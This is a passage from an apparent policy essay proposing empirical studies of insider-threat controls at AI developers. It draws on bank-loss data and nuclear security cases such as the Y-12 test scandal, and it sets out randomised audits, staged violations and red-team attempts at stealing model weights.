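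These cases are consistent with the bank evidence that vetting misses many offenders. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, before Yemen arrested him for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it.

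The cases also point to risks that a study of single offenders would miss. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. An AI developer's equivalent of guards are the security engineers who manage access and read the logs, so a study should count them as exposed and not only as part of the controls.

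But nuclear cases can't replace the bank data. Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose serious failures, so their cases can't show how many well-guarded sites had the same weaknesses and no theft. There are also too few cases for statistics. A US regulator's study identified 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980. That is seven years of data from a national industry, and less than half of the 73 incidents needed to detect a halving of the rate.

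Nuclear material is also physical, so an accurate inventory can reveal that some is missing. Inventories help less with material that a plant handles in bulk, and insiders have taken some of it without anyone noticing. Copying model weights removes nothing that an inventory could show as missing, so a developer depends entirely on its records of who copied what.

Banks and nuclear sites together provide stronger evidence for controls than either does alone. Excessive trust in long-serving staff, ignored warnings, and rules that managers let people break recur in cases where the offenders had very different motives. The evidence on ethics training and staff treatment shows no such agreement. Bunn and Sagan recommend reducing discontent among employees because it is cheap and has other benefits, but they say nobody knows how much discontent contributes to serious acts such as stealing nuclear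 material.

### A feasible study

A realistic study would begin with each developer reporting incidents and violations confidentially, on the same form, to a regulator or an independent body. The legal reports that developers must already file are too narrow for this. A shared form would avoid a problem in the bank data, where each bank set its own minimum for recording a loss, so Curti and Migueis had to discard every loss below $20,000, the highest minimum at any bank. AI developers would need an agreed list of events to report rather than a minimum loss, because a theft of information has no price when it happens.

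Nuclear safety offers a model for sharing lessons from incidents. After an accident or near miss, a plant investigates the underlying cause and shares its findings through the World Association of Nuclear Operators or a national body. The American body also inspects plants to see whether they have applied the lessons. In 2014 Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for nuclear security, where operators are more secretive. AI developers would be similarly reluctant to pool their incidents, and the pool would be of little use to science if it stayed as private as ORX's database of bank losses.

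Most of the data would come from near misses, which might include attempts to copy weights without approval, shared passwords, disabled logging and use of an unfiltered model outside an approved project. Developers would also record how many staff and contractors had each type of access and for how long, to measure the exposure for each type of violation.

Researchers could then compare teams within one company. Suppose that a developer introduces surprise audits in 18 randomly chosen teams and waits until the following year to audit another 18. Suppose also that teams without audits average five violations a year, that teams typically differ from the average by half, and that audits halve the rate. By Keene's formula, the study would have 80% power. It would record about 135 violations, whereas 73 would be enough if all teams were alike. With 50 people per team, the study would need 1,800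 staff, so one large developer could finish it in a year or two.

Random assignment keeps the results from being distorted by companies tightening controls after trouble. The nuclear industry has the same problem: security experts in 18 countries named incidents far more often than any other factor as the main reason for recent changes in security policy. An experiment would not justify delaying an essential protection, such as two-person approval for copying weights, but developers could reasonably randomise the order in which teams get surprise audits, compulsory leave or a test on security rules. Teams that work closely together should get the change at the same time, because habits may otherwise spread between the groups being compared.

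The study would also need to measure detection in both groups, because audits should both deter violations and expose more of them. Testers could stage harmless violations at random times and count how many the developer noticed. They would need about 40 staged violations in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 60% with 80% power. Dividing the number of recorded violations by the detection rate would then estimate the true number.

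Soltes used a similar method to test companies' hotlines. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) describes sending four enquiries about possible misconduct, such as bribery and harassment, to nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that didn't work. The published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), reports that about 10% of companies did not respond promptly.

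Staged violations may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so researchers should also compare two independent ways of finding real ones. Suppose log monitoring finds 12 violations, colleagues report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 4 of the 10 that colleagues reported, or 40%, which suggests its 12 are about 40% of all violations and the total is about 30. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous violations are likely to appear on both lists and well-hidden ones on neither.

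The developer's own managers should not know when tests will happen. At Y-12, years before the break-in, the security contractor received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. The US Department of Energy's inspector general later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded whether they had been shot. A developer that could lose a contract or licence over a low detection rate would have a similar reason to cheat.

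To include staff ethics in the test, researchers would have to survey staff before counting violations and keep the answers from their managers. A panel from outside the company should then classify each case without knowing the team's survey score or controls. The panel would record theft, tampering, misuse, carelessness and public-interest disclosure separately, using rules the researchers had published in advance.

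Even a successful study of minor violations would leave predictions of weight theft largely untested, because developers are unlikely to record 73 such thefts even between them. Developers could test the relevant controls directly by having skilled staff attempt the theft in different ways. If 30 attempts all failed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 10% of the time. An insider who could try repeatedly without getting caught could still have a good chance of success.

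The testers would also have to be as inventive as a real thief. Researchers who examined 120 types of tamper-evident seal defeated every one, in about five minutes on average, in ways the usual inspection would miss. Real insiders can also check whether they are under investigation, as Hanssen did by searching the FBI's database for his own name. Some of the attempts should therefore come from people who know how the monitoring works, including those who run it.
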